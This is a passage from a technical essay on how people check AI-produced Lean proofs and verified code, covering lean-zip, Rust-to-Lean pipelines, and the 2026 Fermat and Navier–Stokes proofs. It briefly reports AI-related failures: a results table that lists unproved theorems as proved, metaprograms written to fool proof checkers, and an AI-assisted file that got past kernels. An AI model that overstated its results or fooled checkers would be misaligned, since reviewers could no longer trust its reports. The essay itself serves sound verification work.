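*Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) specifies sorting in an equivalent way, as returning a sorted permutation of the input. A list of numbers has only one sorted permutation, so the specification determines the output for every input.

Weak specifications also turn up in practice. For *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications for which AI systems must write code and prove it correct. In a random sample of those that a model had translated between languages, they found a handful with trivial solutions. Some had lost a condition in translation, and others were already incomplete in the human-written original.

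A specification can determine every output of a program and still leave out something users need, such as speed. In the benchmark *Vero* (2026), GPT-5.5 had to write and verify a library of sorted containers. The original library finds an item by bisection, which halves the search range at each step. GPT-5.5 replaced this with a scan from the start of the list, which is easier to reason about, and met all 49 specifications. In a list of a million items, a scan may need a million comparisons, while bisection needs about 20.

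Termination is just as easy to leave out. Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software, proved that every run of a Rust parser returns normally, fails in a controlled way, or never ends. A parser that always ran forever would satisfy this property.

A slow, obviously correct program can serve as the specification in place of a long list of conditions. In his talk *Lean* (2026), de Moura gives an AI system a three-line function on trees and asks for a version that computes the same result without deep recursion. The system returns 70 lines of code and proof. An engineer could do the same for sorting, with a simple insertion sort as the specification.

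### What Claude proved about lean-zip

The best-known AI-verified program in Lean is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Anthropic's Claude write it in early 2026. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay on de Moura's website, describes four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including its core compression method, DEFLATE.
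2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude proved theorems about it.
4. Claude started on a faster version, with a proof that it matches the first. This work was unfinished when the essay appeared in February.

The main theorem, with shorter names, is:

```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
  decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
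```

The theorem means that compressing any data under one gibibyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back the original. The size limit comes from the proof, not from zlib. Claude used "fuel", a counter that makes a function stop after a set number of steps, and one gibibyte was a size the available fuel could cover. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) shows a later version of the theorem for raw DEFLATE that lets the caller choose the limit. By then the project had taken about 660 Claude sessions over two months.

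This theorem would also hold for a pair of functions that left the data unchanged, so other evidence, such as the zlib tests, has to show that lean-zip is compatible with other software. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, not files from unknown sources.

People had proved similar theorems by hand. Senjak (2018) wrote a DEFLATE compressor in Coq and proved that decompression reverses it. Lean-zip was new in how little human guidance Claude needed.

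### Two faults outside the proofs

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later traced the Collatz bug, published *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He had asked a Claude agent to attack lean-zip by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones make it crash. He first removed the theorems and documentation so Claude wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. He also removed the optional links to the original C library.

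Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, using tools that detect memory errors, and completed 105.8 million runs. It found no memory errors in the code compiled from lean-zip's Lean source, but it found two other faults.

The first was in lean-zip's archive parser, which opens ZIP files. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and the parser requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program, so an attacker could use such a file for a denial-of-service attack. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the figure first. Nobody had proved any theorems about the archive parser.

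The second fault was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. It calculated this sum in 64 bits, so if n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. This *heap buffer overflow* affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger it through lean-zip.

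Both attacks used the same unchecked number, so one comparison in the archive parser would have blocked them. The release notes for Lean 4.29.1, dated 14 April 2026, describe a runtime fix that turns the overflow into an out-of-memory error.

People disagreed about whether these faults counted against the proofs. De Moura had told an audience in March that Claude proved the code correct: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." Gopinathan challenged that claim in his title, though he called the absence of memory errors in the application code the more remarkable result. In a social media reply to a post about the article, Weissenbacher (2026) objected that the faults were in unverified code. Others answered that users run the whole program and don't care which part crashes.

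Neither fault makes any theorem about lean-zip false, so Weissenbacher is right about the proofs. But de Moura's description was too broad. It left out the unverified parser and the runtime, and the theorem he showed has a size limit, so it didn't cover every input.

### From Rust to Lean, step by step

Most production software isn't written in Lean, so engineers who want to verify it have to translate it first. For Rust, they can use two tools called Charon and Aeneas. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, apply them to SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. A small example, slightly simplified, comes from ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers:

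```
fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let k = (*x * 1_290_168) >> 32;
    *x = *x - k * 3329;
}
```

This replaces x with its remainder after division by 3329. The constant 1,290,168 is 2³² / 3329, rounded up. Multiplying x by it and dropping the last 32 bits gives the quotient, k, without a slow division. If x is 5,000, for example, k is 1 and the result is 1,671.

Charon takes the Rust compiler's intermediate form of this code, and Aeneas turns it into a Lean function:

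```
def reduce (x : U64) : Result U64 := do
  let y ← x * 1290168
  let k ← y >>> 32
  let z ← k * 3329
  x - z
```

Lean functions don't overwrite memory, so this one returns the new value instead. Aeneas can translate the code this way because Rust's compiler strictly controls which parts of a program may change a value. `Result` allows for failure, since any of these operations could produce a number outside the 64-bit range. The theorem is that if x is less than 2 × 3329, the function succeeds and returns the remainder.

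| Step | Who or what does it | Checked or trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the compiler's intermediate form | Charon | Trusted |
| Translate it into Lean | Aeneas | Trusted |
| Describe library functions and processor instructions that the tools can't translate | People and AI agents | Trusted after review |
| Write the specification | People and AI agents | Trusted after review and testing |
| Write the proof | AI prover | The kernel checks it |
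| Check the proof | Kernel | Trusted, but other checkers can repeat the check |
| Compile the Rust for users | Rust compiler | Trusted |

The last step starts from the Rust code, not from the Lean version. If Aeneas mistranslated a function, the kernel could accept a valid theorem about the wrong function. Many mistranslations would make the proof fail, but the dangerous ones leave out failures that can occur in the Rust code, such as an overflow.

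Ho and colleagues' development has 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, about 14 to one. Verifying one layer of ML-KEM originally took them about six months. By September 2026, an agent could formalize, implement and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week. People then spent a few days reviewing the result.

The theorems cover what the code computes, but not whether its running time reveals secret keys. SymCrypt's developers test the compiled programs separately for such leaks. The proofs use native evaluation, so they rely on Lean's compiler as well as Rust's.

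### Where one project ran into trouble

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe their experience with eight pieces of code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero. These projects produce short cryptographic certificates that a computation ran correctly. Klaus and colleagues used Aeneas for some of the code and a similar tool, Hax, for the rest. Most of the technical problems they list came up before anyone could start a proof:

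- The tools and libraries needed different versions of Lean, so at first they couldn't be built together.
- Aeneas couldn't translate functions that work for many number types, or calls to outside libraries. Klaus and colleagues therefore rewrote one such function, `fold_matrix`, as a simpler function, `fold_step`, and verified that. They describe the two as equivalent, but no step in the pipeline checks this.
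- An independent analysis found that Hax's translations of some Rust patterns didn't match what the Rust code does. Klaus and colleagues avoided those patterns.

The AI provers handled case distinctions and simple arithmetic well, but people still had to find *loop invariants* (facts that stay true each time a loop repeats) and decide what to assume about outside code.

The project's main example is a function that returns the smallest of up to three limits. Klaus and colleagues stated six theorems about it. The AI prover Aleph proved two. The other four still ended in `sorry` in May 2026, though the summary table lists six theorems under "What was proved".

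One of Aleph's two theorems is also narrower than its description. According to the description, the function's result never exceeds a certain limit. The Lean statement covers only calls in which one of the other limits is absent. The theorem doesn't prove the bound for the remaining calls, though it holds there too because the function picks the smallest limit.

### Narrowing the gap

Developers can test a specification before they prove anything about it. Ho and colleagues write specifications that Lean can run, then compare the results with the official test values for each cryptographic standard. They can also run the specification and the Rust code on the same inputs and investigate any difference. These tests can catch a misread standard or a mistranslation, but only on the inputs tested.

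An automatic comparison can also tie a rewritten model to the original code. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) reports a proof about Binder, the part of Android that passes messages between apps and the system. The code reads untrusted bytes through a *union*, a piece of memory that a program can interpret in several ways. Aeneas doesn't support unions, so Klaus replaced this one with an array of 40 bytes. Checks during compilation confirm that every size and position in the array matches the real kernel structures.

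The theorem is that for any input, this part of Binder returns either a valid object or an error and never crashes. Klaus notes that the theorem doesn't cover the rest of the message path, the original union code, or one axiom about the sizes of types.

Developers can also put their assumptions into the theorem. In *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) verified how StarkWare, a blockchain company, turns the claim that a program ran to completion into a system of equations. They rewrote in Lean the code that generates the equations for each component, but not the code that combines the components' data. The theorem assumes, as explicit hypotheses, that the combining code works. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) takes a similar approach and describes a statement's trusted base as "literally its hypothesis list". However, that list covers only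 assumptions about the system under study, and users must also trust the Lean kernel and their own hardware.

A verified compiler removes the need to assume that the machine code behaves as the source program does. Carlsson and Rönning (2022) used one, CakeML, to compile the verified compressor in *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL*, so a proof connects their program to its machine code. Lean-zip has no such proof.

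Another option is to verify the machine-level code directly. A researcher at zkSecurity has AI agents write assembly code and prove it correct in Lean, so no compiler for a higher-level language is involved. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that optimized assembly matched functions written in Lean, so that the fast assembly could replace the slow Lean code. This worked for tiny functions, but neither its author nor several AI models could get it to work for larger ones.

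### From a Lean theorem to a chip

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, extends the chain to hardware. In five weeks, he directed a group of Claude agents that produced a compiler, a small operating system and a processor design. No person reviewed the proofs. Different kinds of checks connect the stages:

| Link | Check |
|---|---|
| From the specification to the circuit descriptions that Lean generates | Lean's kernel |
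| From those descriptions to the Verilog, a hardware language, that the chip tools read | A solver that looks for inputs on which the two differ |
| The synthesis step, which turns Verilog into logic gates | A *miter*, a circuit that compares the outputs of two designs |
| From the Verilog to the finished network of gates | The same kind of solver as in the second link |

The kernel can't check the later links because no public tool translates arbitrary Verilog into Lean. A solver can still give strong evidence that two circuits match, but the user then has to trust the solver and the software that prepares its input. Different agents built the three kinds of checker. The checkers disagreed twice during the project, and the agents had to compare the files byte by byte to resolve the disagreements.

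The first link also covers only part of the chip. In the design Hickey first submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 *flip-flops*, circuits that each store one bit, came from descriptions that the kernel had checked. AI agents wrote the Verilog for the other 614 directly. A solver can confirm that the gates match this Verilog, but not that the Verilog does what Hickey wanted.

Hickey reports these differences and treats them as a finding about how far a small team can currently take hardware verification. Manufacturing will add another step that no theorem covers. Hickey expects the first chips in May 2027.

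## How the large AI proofs of 2026 were checked

A theorem of pure mathematics is not about a compiled program or a chip, so a user only has to trust the checkers and the statement. In 2026 AI systems produced several Lean proofs that are far too long to read, and public records show how people checked some of them.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes the work and how the team checked it. The only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. They sometimes commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

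The proof follows the 1990s argument of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. A solution to Fermat's equation would produce an unusual elliptic curve called the Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve is *modular*, meaning that certain numbers computed from the curve match the coefficients of a highly symmetric function called a modular form. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then gives a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist, so there can be no solution.

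Anthropic reports that the agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. It gives each theorem a "card" that holds the statement and, once an agent has found one, the proof. The final proof uses 29,511 of these theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. It has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 15 months.

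On the evening of 17 August, Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved. This did not guarantee a complete proof, because Prove2Me checks each card separately and assumes that the statements of any cited cards are true. If two cards cited each other, both could pass without either theorem being proved, since each proof would rely on the other's statement. When someone on the team asked whether the theorem was now formalized, a Claude agent replied that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

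The team then checked the proof in stages:

1. The next morning, they recompiled all 29,511 cards from source outside the platform.
2. A day later, they built everything as a single Lean project. This rules out circular citations, which the kernel never accepts. The build fails unless the theorem depends on exactly Lean's three standard axioms, and it also derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.
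3. They ran comparator, which matched the theorem with a reference file that imports only Mathlib and replayed the proof through the kernel.
4. They ran nanoda, which accepted every declaration. They had changed nanoda to make it faster, and they published the changes, which leave its typing rules alone.

Agents also reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a lemma that depended on cancelling r from r·F = r·G to get F = G. But on an elliptic curve, some nonzero points become zero when multiplied by r, and adding one to G changes G but not r·G. Another agent objected, and the first posted a correction. A false lemma like this can't get into the finished proof unless a checker fails, so these reviews mainly saved time.

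### Why this case is easy to trust

The theorem, with its variables renamed and its hypotheses slightly rearranged, is:

```
theorem fermat_last_theorem (n x y z : ℕ)
    (hn : 3 ≤ n) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z) :
  x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

The formal statement uses only natural numbers, addition, powers and order, all of which come from Lean and Mathlib. It avoids subtraction and division, which can return unexpected default values in Lean. A reader can compare the statement with the textbook theorem in a minute, and Mathlib's maintainers have checked their own version.

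None of the 13 million lines can change what this statement means, even if they contain a strange definition. The definition of *modular* is an example. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the proof with the papers behind it. The usual definition of a modular curve is geometric, but the Lean definition only requires matching coefficients, and Asher's audit didn't find a Lean proof that connects the two. This doesn't matter for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the proof shows that the Frey curve is modular and that a modular Frey curve is impossible, and the kernel checks that both steps use the same definition. The first step should fail if the definition is too strict, and the second should fail if it is too weak.

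The Lean versions of the theorems of Ribet, Wiles and others cover only the cases that this proof needs, which matters to anyone who wants to use these intermediate results. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. Asher found no mathematical error in the results he examined.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize the same theorem, describes his review in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog. He compiled the code, ran comparator and reported that "it checks out". He was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right, so he thinks the formalization adds nothing to the mathematics. He does think it shows how much AI systems can now formalize.

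Buzzard also looked for cheating by having an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The agent returned about 100 lines, which defined a convenience tactic. This check was sensible because the two kernel bugs found in July could be exploited only by a metaprogram, but it depends on the agent's list being complete.

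His review wasn't fully independent. Anthropic had given him access to a machine with 500 GB of memory, and if he ran comparator there, he was trusting a machine that the proof's authors controlled. He also mentions compiling the code before he mentions running comparator, and if he did both in that order on the same machine, he broke comparator's rule against building the solution first.

The project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33. People have found soundness bugs in both series, and both predate the fix for the field-extraction fault that the official kernel and nanoda shared. I still think a fake proof is very unlikely, because the agents were following a published proof that experts had studied for three decades, and the files plainly develop the theory it needs. With a new theorem, there would be no published proof to follow.

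### Navier–Stokes: a trusted theorem and an untrusted paper

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u  =  ν Δu − ∇p + f        div u = 0
```

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. The question is whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the public repository for the proof, it can. For every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. A second theorem covers fluids whose motion is periodic in space.

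According to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison, the agents found the proof in about 88 hours and used about 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times as many as the Fermat project used. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce the Lean version.

This statement is harder to review than Fermat's because it depends on definitions of a smooth solution, bounded energy, and acceptable starting conditions and forces. Because the theorem is that no solution exists, too strict a definition of "solution" also makes it easier to prove. For example, if the Lean definition accidentally required the pressure to be zero everywhere, ordinary flows would not count as solutions and the theorem would be nearly worthless. A reviewer can test for this by proving that flows with known formulas, including some with varying pressure, satisfy the definition.

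It isn't clear who wrote the formal statement or who reviewed its definitions. A commenter on Computational Complexity wrote that "presumably" someone had checked the statement carefully by now. The definitions are public, so outside experts can check them, but the kernel's result doesn't show whether any have.

The evidence from checkers is stronger. Twenty-seven checkers accept the Lean Kernel Arena's file navier-stokes-euler, which appears to be an export of this proof. That is more checkers than anyone has reported running on the Fermat proof.

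Mathematicians also want to know whether the 166-page paper is right, and the Lean proof doesn't settle that. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the argument it was given was wrong.

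They found milder mismatches in the Navier–Stokes paper. Lemma 8.6 concerns an equation Nφ = F, where F is a smooth periodic function in two dimensions and N is a derivative in a fixed direction. The paper claims that m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control m derivatives of φ, but the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5.

The numbers come from writing F as a sum of waves. Each derivative multiplies a wave of frequency k by about k, and undoing N can multiply it by about k again, so controlling m derivatives of φ means allowing for m + 1 factors of k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/k^(m+4), which becomes 1/k³ after multiplying by those factors. In two dimensions there are roughly k waves with frequency near k, so the total behaves like the sum of k × 1/k³ = 1/k², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and sums 1/k⁴ instead.

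Lean hasn't checked the paper's bound, though the bound may well be correct, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The Lean version also uses a different bound and a different argument for another estimate, on how pressure carries energy through a region. The complete Lean proof uses its own versions, so the main theorem doesn't depend on the paper's.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. That result covers every possible text, so it is little help in judging how hard it is to compare one particular paper with one Lean project. People can make that comparison lemma by lemma, as they themselves did. They conclude that the paper needs ordinary peer review, which seems right.

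Peer review will take a while. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was correct but found it very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own work, said the paper "is not written for humans".

Other researchers on the problem also used Lean. On the same day as OpenAI, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced three related results with Lean-checked proofs. He held back a fourth, on a version of the equations with weaker friction, because its Lean check hadn't finished.

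### Two other results

A refutation of one form of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is a good model for publishing a proof. The conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. The refutation, credited to Levent Alpöge, shows that for every C > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1 + C / log log n) such pairs. Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* packages the proof for comparator and identifies one short file for readers to audit. That file imports only Mathlib, defines the number of pairs and states the theorem.

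This statement is also robust to small mistakes. If the definition counted every pair twice, the theorem would still hold, because the extra factor n^(C / log log n) eventually exceeds any constant and C can be as large as we like. Lean's default values for logarithms and division could distort the formula when n is very small, but the theorem is about arbitrarily large n.

Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom Math's agents turned the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page online reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. People want to use all of its definitions, so an error in an intermediate definition matters here even though it would be harmless if the goal were a single final theorem. At ten minutes per page, one expert would need nearly 1,300 hours to compare the Lean with the original. It isn't clear how much of that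 comparison people have done.

| Result | Statement review | Axioms | Checkers | Public replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | People wrote the goal, and the build derives Mathlib's reviewed version from it | The standard three | Official kernel through comparator, and nanoda with speed patches | Yes, but a full build needs a very large machine |
| Navier–Stokes | Reviewers not clear | Not clear, but anyone can print the report from the public code | 27 of the Arena's 36 entries accept what appears to be its export | Yes |
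| Erdős unit-distance refutation | One short file for readers to audit | Only those that comparator's settings permit | Comparator | Yes |
| Stacks Project | Thousands of statements, extent of review not clear | Not clear | Lean | Not clear |

### A checking procedure

The Lean community publishes five questions for anyone who claims to have a Lean proof. Is the code in a proper repository? Does it build? Does the build include the file with the main theorem? Does the theorem use only the standard axioms? Does the formal statement match what its author claims to have proved? The third question is easy to overlook, but a project can build without errors because Lean never opened the file that contains the theorem.

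These questions suit a cooperative author. For an AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed, reviewers should first confirm that the statement is the intended one, since even a perfect check of the wrong theorem is wasted effort. They should then run Comparator, and only after that any ordinary build.

| Step | Failure it catches | Cost where known |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write or read the trusted statement and every definition behind it | A proof of the wrong claim | About a minute for Fermat, probably days for a subject with new definitions |
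| 2. Try to refute the statement, and prove consequences it should have | Mistakes that expert readers miss | Not reported, though AI audits found such mistakes in 11 of 50 expert formalizations |
| 3. Run comparator on a fresh machine | A changed statement, a hidden `sorry`, an added axiom or a theorem that skipped the kernel | Typically about 96 seconds, but hours for the largest proofs |
| 4. Run kernels by other authors | A bug in one kernel | 16 minutes of processor time for nanoda on all of Mathlib |
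| 5. Repeat any compiled calculations with other software | A fault in Lean's compiler or libraries | From a few seconds to more than anyone can afford |
| 6. Inspect code that is neither a definition nor a proof | Metaprograms written to fool the tools | About 100 lines for Fermat |
| 7. Compare the paper's lemmas with the Lean versions | A paper that claims more than Lean checked | Under four minutes for a model to confirm one suspected mismatch, probably months for a whole paper |
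| 8. Keep the export and run newer checkers later | Bugs that nobody knew about at the time | Storage, and the time for each new run |

Checking the proof by machine costs far less than producing it. A clean build of the Fermat project takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores, or about 560 core-hours, which costs roughly $30 at a typical cloud price of about five cents per core-hour. The Next Web estimates that the tokens for writing the proof would have cost $300,000 at list price. The main obstacle to repeating the build is memory, as Anthropic's machine had 512 GiB.

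The last step is harder if someone keeps only the source code. When the Fermat project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of its proof files needed individual repairs. An export file doesn't have this problem, because it contains finished proof terms instead of tactics whose behaviour may change.

People's time is the scarcer resource. The Next Web reports that Mathlib has around 3,000 open contributions and doesn't currently accept AI reviews. Axiom Math's project alone would give Mathlib's reviewers several more libraries' worth of definitions to read. According to Mehta, OpenAI released 719 mathematical manuscripts in one month.

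### How much checking is enough?

A casual reader deciding whether to believe a headline can look for a short trusted statement, a clean axiom report and a comparator run done by someone other than the authors. This takes a few minutes for Fermat. If nobody has said who reviewed the definitions, the reader can accept that Lean checked a proof of something but should wait before believing the headline.

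A journal has a harder job, because it publishes the paper as well as the theorem. This difficulty came up in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute (2025) started on Lean's chat server. Elliot Glazer imagined a referee reviewing a paper that leaves a technical lemma to Lean, and thought the best available advice was still to "consult a Lean expert". Timothy Chow pointed out that such a lemma is harder to deal with than a famous conjecture, because it has no standard formal version and the average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper. Journals could reduce the work by asking authors for a trusted statement of every result that relies on Lean and a list linking each numbered lemma to its Lean version, though referees would still have to read the prose.

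Users with a lot at stake, such as a company that relies on a proof about a cryptographic system or an institute that pays out a prize, should take every step that applies, on hardware they control. They should also pay independent reviewers to check the statement. A machine check alone doesn't satisfy the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for the Millennium Prizes, which require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

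The people in Rute's discussion disagreed about how seriously to take deliberate deception. Rute wanted comparator thoroughly tested before anyone needed it, but also worried that he was focusing too much on adversaries, since cranks mostly couldn't get Lean to compile and honest users seemed to be using it correctly. Buzzard doubted that more guidance would help with cranks, who would believe their chatbot instead of reading it. Glazer wanted to get as close to certainty as people can, even without an adversary, and suggested translating Lean proofs into Metamath inside an isolated machine. Chow thought it unrealistic to defend against everyone. He argued that people should say which threat they are guarding against, because a government promoting a weak cipher has almost unlimited resources, while a model that is good at finding subtle bugs may have no intent to deceive.

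Chow's approach seems the most practical, but the threats have changed since that discussion in December 2025. Seven months later, an AI-assisted file got past both the official kernel and nanoda. Running several kernels, which in 2025 was a precaution for the unusually cautious, now looks like the minimum for a new theorem that a model has proved by long search.
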